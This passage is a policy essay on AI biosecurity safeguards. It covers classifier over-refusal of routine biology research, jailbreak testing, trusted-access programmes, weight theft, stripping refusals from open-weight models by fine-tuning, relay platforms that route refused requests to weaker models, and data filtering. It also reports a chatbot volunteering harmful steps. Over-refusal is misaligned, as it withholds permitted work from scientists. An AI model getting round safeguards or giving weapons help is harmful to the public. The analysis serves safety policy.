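Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that its safeguards are unbreakable. Their published standards require less than that, such as that attackers can't reliably get around the safeguards for long. It is hard to design a test for this because attackers change their methods after every repair, and a single universal jailbreak can work for everyone who obtains it.

Safeguard testing is usually measured in hours. Anthropic's 1,736 hours would take one person about ten months of full-time work, but 200 hobbyists could match that in a week by spending nine hours each, and only one of them has to succeed. However, an hour of a paid tester's time probably achieves more than an hour of a novice's. In the first programme, Sharma and colleagues described the system's design to the testers and told them which of their answers had passed, feedback that a novice doesn't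 get.

Paid testers are allowed to keep trying, so their programmes mostly measure the classifiers without the account monitoring. Testers needed about 198,000 queries to find one high-risk jailbreak in Anthropic's final system. If a company hypothetically suspended each account after 100 such queries, an attacker working at the same rate would go through nearly 2,000 accounts. Monitoring therefore makes a safeguard that is merely difficult to break much stronger. But skilled attackers need fewer attempts, and they are the most likely to share what they find.

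For the novice tier, the number of universal jailbreaks matters less than how long each one works. One jailbreak that lasts 18 days gives as many days of unguarded help as six that last three days each, but it is far more useful to someone who needs help throughout a long piece of laboratory work. If a company reports only the share of days with a public jailbreak, readers cannot see this difference. A jailbreak that its finder keeps private may also work for longer, because the company has to find it through its own monitoring.

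Many jailbreaks also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, where it normally scored 74.2%. Under two jailbreaks that had worked against the previous generation of classifiers, it scored 32.3% and 49%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first jailbreak left the model little better than chance. But the gap between the two scores worried the researchers, because it suggests that attackers could find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy much less.

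The standard for safeguards also depends on how capable the model is. A jailbreak that gives access to half of a model's knowledge may be harmless if the model is weak but harmful if it is much better. A failure rate that is tolerable today could therefore become intolerable after two more generations, even if the safeguards never get worse. This is an argument for raising the standard as training continues, and a company that could not do so would have a specific reason to stop training.

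A reasonable standard for the novice tier is that no universal jailbreak stays usable by the people likely to want it for close to the length of a weapons project. Companies could make this checkable by publishing how long each jailbreak worked before they closed it, without saying how it worked. Anthropic has come closest to doing this, reporting in February 2026 that it had gone six months or more without a public universal jailbreak that it knew of.

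### The experts' complaint

In April 2026, several biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies told the New York Times that the existing protections were poor, and one compared them to a "flimsy wooden fence". According to a summary by SFist, a San Francisco news site, widely available chatbots had given the experts detailed responses about obtaining genetic material, modifying pathogens and releasing them in public places. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot volunteered steps he had not asked about, with a "level of deviousness and cunning that I just found chilling". The company added safeguards after his tests, but he thought them insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described answers that combined scientific knowledge with planning.

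Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. They acknowledged continuing risks and said they were strengthening their safeguards.

The first half of that reply is weak because a chatbot can help a novice by putting public information together. The claim about harm also goes beyond the companies' own evaluations, which no longer rule out meaningful help to novices. The companies may have meant only that these particular answers were harmless. That could be true, but outsiders cannot check it without reading the answers.

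The experts' evidence is also limited, partly because Relman and Esvelt are specialists who probably got more from the chatbots than a novice would. A few alarming conversations also cannot show how often a chatbot fails, or whether the same method would keep working for weeks. The experts said an attack would still take significant expertise.

Their criticism applies best to the industry as a whole, since a novice can choose whichever chatbot has the weakest protections. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a University of Cambridge study from July that found Boko Haram militants using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek for purposes that included designing explosive devices. Explosives are not biological weapons, and companies have weaker safeguards for them. Still, the militants evidently did not limit themselves to one company, and classifiers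 on Claude cannot block questions put to another chatbot.

Some protections have improved since the experts spoke. Google changed the safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro while SecureBio was finishing its paper on BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse hazardous biology questions and answer harmless ones. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the model's refusals of hazardous questions rose by almost 30% within three months, and that its answers to permitted questions did not suffer.

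xAI reported that its Grok 4.6 model, released in August 2026, refused 59.2% of the dangerous tasks in an outside company's test, the best result of any leading system tested. The designers had worded the tasks to look innocent, so the test is much harder than a set of openly harmful questions. Even so, the model failed to refuse about two tasks in five, far above the one-in-20 target that xAI set for its own tests in 2025.

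### What wrong refusals cost biologists

A student who wants to know why a cell culture died may ask almost the same question as a novice who wants to make a virus, so any safeguard that withholds the answer from the novice will sometimes withhold it from the student too.

Anthropic's final system flagged only one query in 2,000, and some of those were presumably dangerous. But the flagged queries come mostly from people who ask about biology and chemistry. If such questions made up 1% of all traffic (an invented figure) and drew every flag, the system would refuse one in 20 of them. Sharma and colleagues saw a milder form of this in 2025, when their classifiers made more mistakes on chemistry questions than on ordinary conversation.

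LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports much worse figures for working scientists. LatchBio, a biology software company, gave AI agents routine research tasks on sensitive subjects, and dangerous requests in innocent wording. In nearly every combination of model and software tested, the agents refused the routine tasks more often than the dangerous ones. Filters on OpenAI's service blocked 40% of the routine tasks before GPT-5.5 began work, while GPT-5.5 refused only 4% after reasoning about the task.

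On LatchBio's test, the filters stopped honest scientists more often than disguised attackers, the opposite of what they should do. LatchBio concluded that the filters were reacting to sensitive subject matter rather than to what the user was trying to do. The problem was worse for work that requires stricter laboratory precautions, where an accident or an attack would also do the most harm. But the company chose tasks that would be harder to tell apart than most biology questions, and it sells to biologists, who want fewer refusals.

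The results also suggest that filters need not be this crude. LatchBio found that Grok 4.6's refusals came mainly from the model's own judgement, unlike those of the other models it had assessed. Grok did better than its rivals, refusing more of the dangerous tasks while completing 64.8% of the routine ones, but that still left more than a third of legitimate work undone. SecureBio calls the trade-off between refusing too little and too much "real but bounded" and thinks developers can ease it by defining more carefully which knowledge is dangerous, a view the change to Gemini supports.

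Unlike a filter, a model's own judgement can change unexpectedly from one version to the next, as the early GPT-6.2 Astra showed. Letting the model's reasoning decide difficult cases, with a narrow classifier behind it for the most dangerous subjects, would probably serve biologists better than putting a broad filter in front of the model.

Deliberate caution adds to the harm from mistaken refusals. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026, in Spanish) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of OpenAI's test questions about hands-on knowledge relevant to biological threats, while a version with the same weights for approved organisations refused 9.4%. OpenAI is therefore willing to answer about one in five of these questions for an approved laboratory but not for the public. The people most affected are students and scientists at small institutions,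 who are the least likely to have approved access or an experienced colleague to ask.

Refusals also complicate safety testing. On the same questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% when refusals counted as failures and 90% when they counted as successes. The human expert baseline, which OpenAI uses as its warning level, was 80%. OpenAI uses the higher score as a precaution, but the true score could be anywhere between the two, and the range widens as the model refuses more.

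Some scientists worry that tighter restrictions could hold back medicine. Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher quoted by SFist, has used AI to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. He says newer versions of the tool can produce proteins that might help against cancer but might also create new toxins. Classifiers on a chatbot would not stop work with a specialised tool like his, but they could slow down the many people who use a general model to plan experiments, read papers or work out why an experiment failed.

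These drawbacks are acceptable at the novice tier if the blocking stays narrow. An experienced biologist who gets a wrong refusal can usually read the original paper, ask a colleague or use an older model, whereas a novice has fewer alternatives. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers were narrow, but its more recent approach is much broader. The Irish Times reported in September that Fable, Anthropic's leading model, hands most requests about biology and chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which the company considers safer in those fields. A biologist without special access therefore gets most answers in these fields from the previous generation of model, much as they would under a training halt.

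## Trusted access for vetted biologists

Many chatbots refuse to identify which mutations help the Covid virus spread, according to Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?* (in Bulgarian), which relays an April 2026 TIME article. Most users never notice these refusals, but they hinder researchers who study the virus. James Diggans, who works on biosecurity policy at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, told TIME that he found the refusals frustrating but thought they were the right decision.

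According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*, Anthropic acknowledged in September that a classifier cannot allow all the benefits of biological research and also prevent the harm, because a vaccine and a weapon draw on the same knowledge. Telling the two uses apart requires information about the person asking. Under trusted access, a company checks a user's identity, institution and purpose before relaxing its safeguards for them.

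Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 1,000 members of the public who ask a certain question means harm, compared with one in 100,000 scientists at approved laboratories. Answering the scientists would then help about 100 times as many honest people for each dangerous one, so it could be sensible to answer them even if answering the public would be reckless. Trusted access works only if the checks separate the two groups.

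### One set of weights, two refusal limits

OpenAI has published more about its programme than its rivals have about theirs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (April 2026) announced a specialised model for qualified business customers in the United States. The drug companies Amgen and Moderna were among the first users. In September, OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide.

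The version that followed in June, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, was a different model from the one the public used. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 further on life-science data and trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes trusted access as "the primary safeguard" for the model.

GPT-Rosalind-6, released on October 30, is a cleaner test of what vetting can do. According to Infobae, which reported on its system card, the model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI added no training data or fine-tuning. The two products differ in what they will answer and who may use them. The same weights can behave differently because a model's answers also depend on settings and instructions that the developer controls. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a control that makes Astra stricter with flagged users, and GPT-Rosalind-6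 may use a similar control to be less strict with vetted users.

The model still refuses requests for help with making biological weapons. On OpenAI's test of hands-on biological risk knowledge, it refused 9.4% of the time, about a third of Astra's rate. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had refused only 1.8% of the time, so approved scientists received a more capable model that refused about five times as often. One likely reason is that OpenAI did not repeat the training that had taught the earlier version to answer.

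Comparing the two products also gives a better estimate of Astra's knowledge. Refusals in the public version hide much of that knowledge without removing it, so Astra's true score on this test could be anywhere from 63.3% to 90%. The range for GPT-Rosalind-6 was only 78.3% to 85%. If the two differ only in their refusals, Astra's true score is probably in that narrower range, close to OpenAI's warning level.

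### What an organisation has to show

OpenAI approves organisations rather than individual scientists. Each applicant must show that it has a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, proper oversight of its research, and the ability to control who uses the model. For applicants outside government, OpenAI also verifies the business and screens it for compliance problems, which should catch some impostors and shell companies.

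Under the rules for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, an approved customer had to give access only to staff with a legitimate need, revoke it when that need ended, and guard against misuse by insiders. Infobae reports that, for version 6, a qualified person must also review the model's output before it informs an experiment, a publication or an important decision. That review protects an honest laboratory from the model's mistakes, but a malicious scientist would ignore the requirement.

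OpenAI also limits where customers can use GPT-Rosalind-6. The model is available in OpenAI's Work and Codex products, but not in ordinary ChatGPT conversations or through Amazon's cloud service. Developers need separate approval to connect their own software to it. In large organisations, the model is off by default for the first two weeks while administrators try it out.

After approving a customer, OpenAI watches for use that doesn't match the stated purpose. It uses automated classifiers, signs of trouble across an account or organisation, and specialist reviewers, and it can narrow or withdraw access. With GPT-Rosalind-5.5, however, it did not run the automated monitors that block dangerous answers as the model writes them. A customer who turned malicious could therefore have received an answer before anyone at OpenAI noticed the question, unless the model refused. In the addendum for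 version 6, OpenAI lists system safeguards alongside trust-based access, so it may have changed this.

### The biodefence route

Government bodies apply through a separate route, which covers only approved work on biosecurity, public-health preparedness and biodefence. OpenAI described this route in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* in May 2026, along with a scheme for outside developers who build defensive tools. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* that the government work includes early-warning systems, diagnostics and outbreak planning, and that OpenAI had briefed the White House and several federal agencies.

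Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using the model to help design treatments and other medical countermeasures. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, is using it to develop vaccines faster, including one against a strain of Ebola that had no licensed vaccine when the programme began. Two other early partners, Fourth Eon and SecureDNA, use it for DNA screening, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Better screening would make it harder for attackers to order dangerous genetic material, whichever AI model they used.

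OpenAI pays for the outside developers' access, and small teams, non-profits and academics can apply. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* also announced sponsored access for eligible university laboratories, a plan that Infobae describes as covering American universities. These schemes help some of the scientists whom a business programme would leave out, but a researcher who works alone or at a poor university outside the United States may still have no realistic way to get access.

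### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic similarly offers Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone else. The gap between the two groups seems wider than at OpenAI, because most biology questions put to Fable go to an older model, while Astra answers many of them itself.

*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, claims that the US government helped write Anthropic's access programme for Mythos 5.1's biological capabilities. Government involvement would matter because a company has a commercial interest in approving customers, but a single blog post is weak evidence of it.

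Google DeepMind has used a looser form of vetting for AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Since late 2024 it has given the weights to academics who apply and agree to use them only for non-commercial research. The restriction probably owes as much to Google's business interests as to biosecurity. It is also a weaker safeguard than OpenAI's, because Google DeepMind can't see what academics do with the weights after downloading them. OpenAI can cut off a GPT-Rosalind customer within minutes.

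### Who decides who can be trusted

When Anthropic and OpenAI chose to restrict their models in April 2026, some politicians and campaigners thought private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for AI regulation, compared leaving the decisions to them to letting companies decide how much pollution to put in drinking water.

Two months later, the government made some of these decisions, though over hacking rather than biology. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration. Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after their release to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Alex Stamos,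 a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the government's action had a factual basis.

A ban on foreign nationals would use nationality as a proxy for trustworthiness and shut out many of the postdoctoral researchers in American biology laboratories. But governments have information that companies lack, such as intelligence on secret weapons programmes and the names of people under investigation. It would be sensible for officials to warn companies about particular applicants, and for companies to apply published criteria that applicants can challenge.

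### Insiders and stolen accounts

OpenAI checks the organisation, which then checks its own staff. If the organisation does this badly, OpenAI may never learn who is asking the questions. Anthropic had the same weakness when outside firms vetted the contractors who used its models without biological classifiers.

Good checks would not stop every insider either. The senior biodefence researcher who probably sent the anthrax letters in 2001 had a respected employer and a legitimate reason to study the bacterium, so he would have passed any test of identity, institution or purpose that these programmes apply.

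The small number of approved users limits this danger. Suppose that 500 approved organisations each give access to 100 people, and that one person in a million would commit an attack given the ability. With these invented figures, the expected number of dangerous people is 0.05 among the 50,000 approved users and 300 among 300 million members of the public. Even if the model helped each dangerous insider 100 times as much as it helped a novice, insiders would add only as much danger as five novices with unguarded access. But if the public safeguards let 5% of dangerous novices through, 15 would get such access, and insiders would add a third to the remaining danger. Insider checks therefore matter more as a company's public safeguards improve.

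Someone who steals an approved scientist's login gets the same access as an insider without needing a job in a laboratory. OpenAI requires customers to have strong identity controls and looks for signs of unauthorised use. A novice with a stolen login would probably ask questions unlike those of the scientist who owned it, which should help monitors detect the theft, but a skilled thief could imitate the owner's work.

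### Users who hid where they were

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse shows how hard it is to establish who is behind an account. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic suspected in each of the report's five biological cases that the researchers had links to the government or military of a country it excludes, or had deliberately hidden their location and identity. Anthropic's terms exclude China, Iran and Russia, among others. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) lists the subjects of the cases as viruses that spread more easily or evade immunity, bird flu, the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and two projects on toxins.

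The applicants for the grant to work on a mosquito-borne virus described themselves as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. They reached Claude through an intermediary platform that sent their requests through computers in the United States. When Claude rejected a request, the platform passed it to other companies' models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the relay networks, but the operator returned under new identities and kept buying access from resellers.

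Another researcher spent several weeks planning bird flu experiments and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this person from using its most capable models, so the work continued on weaker ones. The work may have been useful defensive research, since knowing which mutations make bird flu more dangerous helps scientists recognise a natural strain that could cause a pandemic.

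Anthropic said the cases "provide evidence of capability" but could not show that anyone would use that capability to make a weapon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that the company seemed to be acting responsibly if its account was accurate, the Greek news site enikos.gr reported. He also thought chatbots had so far affected biological risk relatively little.

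The cases show that an excluded user can keep getting ordinary accounts, but not that trusted access failed, because the press reports don't place any of these researchers in a vetted programme. An account bought from a reseller still has the public safeguards, and Anthropic's classifier blocked the grant application. OpenAI's checks on businesses should be harder to pass than an ordinary sign-up, though a government could offer a real institute with real scientists and a plausible civilian project. Vetting is therefore a much stronger barrier to a lone novice than to a state laboratory.

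Knowing who users were still helped Anthropic. The grant application could have come from a vaccine laboratory, and the military connection was one reason the company was more suspicious of it. But rules based on country are a crude way to use such information, because they also exclude the ordinary civilian scientists behind most of the research that Anthropic traced to hostile states' institutions.

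### Giving a model to some people and not others

OpenAI trained Astra once and then offered it on two sets of terms, one of them for scientists with approved access. Under a training halt, neither group would have received it, and the approved scientists would have kept GPT-Rosalind-5.5. That model scored 28.9% on OpenAI's test of medicinal chemistry, while GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 49.6%. On tasks contributed by working scientists, the score rose from 44% to 61.3%.

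OpenAI ran these tests itself and reported the results at the largest reasoning budget it tried. The tests also compare two generations of model, so they don't show how much the looser refusals helped. A fairer test would give the same research tasks to GPT-Rosalind-6 and the public version of Astra. If the two did equally well, vetted access would add risk for little benefit. If Astra failed mainly because it refused, the case for vetted access would be strong.

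But OpenAI had to train the full model before it could restrict anyone's access, so the weights it withholds from the public already exist. A thief who copied them could choose which requests the model refuses.

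## Stolen weights and open-weight models

OpenAI can use the same weights to give approved scientists fuller answers than it gives the public because it controls the computers that run the model. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere, without OpenAI's classifiers, reviewers or account suspensions.

The copy includes the model's trained refusals, but whoever holds it can train them away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, lists several teams that have done this. One undid the safety training of Llama 2 70B, an early open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Another removed a closed model's protections through a service that let customers retrain it. A company can shut down such a service but can't change a copy on someone else's computer.

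Weights get out either because somebody steals them or because the developer publishes them.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, RAND published a scale for how well a developer protects its weights. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that the developer could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers making a modest, opportunistic effort
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders
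- SL4: routine operations by the world's leading hacking agencies
- SL5: the operations to which those agencies give top priority

The upper levels are much harder to reach than the lower ones. A criminal group that meets a good defence can look for an easier target, but an intelligence agency that wants one company's weights can keep trying for years and recruit people who work there.

On this scale, the precautions against opportunistic theft that Anthropic recommends at the novice tier seem closest to SL2, though Anthropic's standard for itself is stricter. At the expert tier, it recommends roughly SL4 but does not promise to reach that level itself. OpenAI's framework does not specify a RAND level.

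American law does little to back up these promises. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal regime for weight security or outside audits, and considers the current system too reliant on voluntary restraint.

### Is it safe to leave out sophisticated insiders?

Anthropic exempted itself from defending against sophisticated insiders, arguing that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to give many novices a model without safeguards. Whether this is right depends largely on what a thief does with the stolen weights.

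An insider working for a foreign government would give the weights to that government, which would have little reason to share them with amateurs. An insider who sold them to a criminal group would give a handful of people access to the model without safeguards. Neither theft would give many novices an unguarded model, so Anthropic's argument holds. It could fail only if the thief, or someone who later obtained the weights, published them.

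Anthropic expected universal jailbreaks for its protected models to be public on at most 10 to 20% of days, or about 37 to 73 days a year. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1% chance that an insider steals the weights and they become public, and that the stolen model stays useful to novices for three years. The expected exposure from theft is then 1% of 1,095 days, or about 11 days for each year of risk. With these numbers, jailbreaks are the bigger problem, as Anthropic says.

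But by February 2026 Anthropic's classifiers had apparently done better than the company expected. If jailbreaks were public on 2% of days, they would account for about seven days a year, fewer than theft would. The exemption becomes harder to justify as the classifiers improve. A company can also fix a jailbreak but cannot recall published weights.

If someone releases an equally capable open-weight model four months after stolen weights are published, the theft gives novices the same help only four months early, and the expected exposure falls from 11 days to a little over one. This is probably the best defence of the exemption at the novice tier, but an uncomfortable one, because it depends on other developers giving away the same capability.

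The argument also considers only the help a model gives novices, but a thief gets everything the model can do. Anthropic wrote the exemption in May 2025, before it began to worry that its newest models might help sophisticated users. Those users need only one stolen copy, and a state programme is the most likely to corrupt an employee to get it. Anthropic may have tightened its security since, but in its policy it promises only to maintain or improve its existing controls. A security standard justified by the number of novices doesn't suit a model that might also be useful to a weapons programme.

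### How good open-weight models are at biology

In an interview published by RAND, Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biology, described a recent study in which her team tested several open-weight models. The team found that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing the open-weight models' safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thinks many capable actors could obtain such a model and remove its refusals.

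Guerra gave no scores or costs in the interview, so "quite comparable" could cover a range of results. A capable actor isn't a novice, but, as with jailbreaks, somebody with the skill can remove the safeguards once and share the altered model. She also said nobody has a good way to test how much a model would help with an attack from beginning to end.

When OpenAI assessed its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

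OpenAI also tried to estimate how dangerous malicious users could make gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible at biological tasks and let it browse the web. This is a sensible way to test an open-weight model, because outsiders will try the same thing. The altered gpt-oss still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI rated below High. That result is only partly reassuring, because o3 had already outscored most virologists at troubleshooting, and OpenAI sets and interprets the High threshold itself.

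Open-weight models have improved since then. The French non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks.

Another RAND team tested whether AI agents could operate specialised biological software, and concluded that they can manage the initial steps, which could reduce the expertise a user needs (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*). According to the biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026), the most successful agent ran on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model. GLM-5.1 may not be the most capable model tested, because Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks and the researchers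 did not try to get round the refusals. But GLM-5.1 would be more useful to someone who couldn't get round them.

Most open-weight models refuse few hazardous requests even before anyone alters them. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, the best open-weight model among the 52 in SecureBio's refusal test, correctly refused 47.1% of the hazardous requests. GLM-5.2 refused 33.4% of them but none of SaferAI's, which suggests that its behaviour depends heavily on how a request is phrased.

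### Can the four-month lag be applied to biology?

The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by about four months, according to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the leading closed models are less than a year ahead. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives a longer estimate of 6 to 12 months, citing research from 2024 and 2025. The gap may have shrunk since then, or the researchers may have measured it differently.

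Epoch's figure describes general ability, and the gap can be much larger in a particular field. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. It scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). One test was whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 may be closer to its rivals at answering questions than at finishing long pieces of work. If the same is true in biology, written tests will make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

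A small gap in biology benchmark scores can mean that open-weight models have caught up, or that the test no longer measures what the better model can do. The best scores on the Virology Capabilities Test barely rose between May and the autumn of 2026, so a model four months behind the leader would score nearly the same as one six months behind. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer very informative, although some difficult ones still separate the models.

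SaferAI's result is the best reason to think that a lag of a few months also applies to biology, and Guerra's account agrees with it. Nobody appears to have measured the lag in how much each kind of model helps a novice in a laboratory, which matters most. The lag is best treated as a range from four months to a year. On that basis, the help that Anthropic found in Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 would become available without safeguards between January and September 2027.

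The delay still gives public-health agencies and DNA companies a few months' warning of what anyone will soon be able to do, if the closed developers publish what they find. But RAND (2026) warned in August that some biosecurity defences would take years to build and test.

### What else changes when the weights are public

Anthropic discovered the military link behind the mosquito-borne virus project because the requests came through its own computers. If the user had run an open-weight model on a private machine, Anthropic could not have reported the case, and nobody else could have noticed it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless".

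Open-weight models also have benefits, some of which come from the absence of safeguards. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because Claude's guardrails had misclassified the investigation as an attack. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies accepted that the models have "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'.

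That argument is stronger for hacking than for biology. A defender with a good model can find and repair a software flaw within hours, but vaccines and treatments take far longer to reach millions of people after a new outbreak. Attackers therefore have an advantage even when both sides have equal access to AI.

Biologists have reasons to want open-weight models. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes asking several models to research a method for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. A molecular biologist graded the answers from Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model at 85% and Claude Opus 5's at 75%, and the DeepSeek answer cost five cents. One question and one grader are very weak evidence of quality, but the author's frustration matches what LatchBio found. Every mistaken refusal gives an honest scientist a reason to move to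 a model that nobody monitors, and scientists' reliance on such models makes it harder for governments to restrict them later.

Developers of open-weight models seldom test for the danger properly. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four of their proposed criteria, and most met none. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a developer should judge an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced user could get it to do after further training, so an open-weight model would cross a misuse threshold at a lower level of tested ability than a closed one. The rule makes sense because an open-weight developer that underestimates its model can't add a safeguard after release, as a closed developer can.

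### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training

A developer can also try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material by removing passages on hazardous biology from the training text before pretraining. This method, called data filtering, still works after the weights are stolen or openly released, because they don't contain the knowledge for anyone to unlock. It resembles a training halt limited to one subject, since the developer keeps building more capable models but withholds a small part of biology from them.

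The most encouraging evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them without text on dual-use biology. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, which was meant to restore the missing knowledge. Earlier methods of making open-weight models resist tampering had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

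However, *Deep Ignorance* found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool. This matters a great deal for known agents, because scientists have written about them for decades and a model that can search the literature could find much of what the developer left out. The models tested were also far smaller than today's leading ones, and a much larger model might work out missing facts from the ordinary biology left in its training data.

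Results are worse for specialised models trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Scale AI reports that researchers restored the missing ability in less than an hour on a single chip. They also found that the original model held some of the relevant knowledge before retraining. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* explains that the tests measured how well a model predicted viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and a virus's ability to cause disease. A model can improve at these predictions and still be far from designing a working virus.

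*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about protein models. Reversing the filter would cost less than $100, although the cost rises with model size. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says filtering slows or deters adversaries but does not block them. Retraining a model used to take time and experience in computational biology, but AI coding assistants are reducing the need for both. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents may help users restore abilities that developers deliberately left out.

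The two sets of results are probably compatible. The data missing from a sequence model is compact, public and quick to feed back in. A language model that has never read about a subject lacks many connected explanations, and the person restoring them has to collect and prepare the text. Guerra's team would like to make it harder to restore a sequence model's missing data by putting the riskiest biological datasets behind tiered access. She told Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that open-source tools and data, including those from universities, worry her more than drug companies' proprietary data. These restrictions would be most effective for data that nobody has published yet.

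The weakness of filtering in sequence models also matters less for novices. These models are useful mainly for altering or designing biological agents, which takes an expert. A novice trying to make a known agent needs help with laboratory work, and that help would come from a general language model.

Filtering training data is difficult because much of what a novice needs is ordinary laboratory skill, such as how to keep cells alive. Medical students and vaccine researchers need the same skill, and thousands of harmless papers describe it. Removing only material on dangerous pathogens would leave the model able to give most of this help, but removing the laboratory skill too would ruin the model for biology. The finding that filtering did not harm performance on unrelated subjects doesn't show how much it harms performance on closely related ones.

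*ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks, supports a compromise in which developers leave the most dual-use abilities out of widely available models, especially open-weight ones, and keep them for accredited researchers. It suggests suppressing the ability to evade DNA screening everywhere and offering some other abilities in tiers. Someone could still steal the weights of the researchers' version, but that would be one closely guarded model instead of every model on the market.

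Some developers already filter, and SecureBio's *2025 in Review* says the developers of several frontier models used its lists of dangerous topics to do so. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* judges that private companies have limited incentives to build robust safeguards for open-weight models, so developers of these models have less reason to filter. Filtering is well worth doing, particularly before an open release, but the evidence doesn't support relying on it alone.

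### What open release does to safeguards and to a halt

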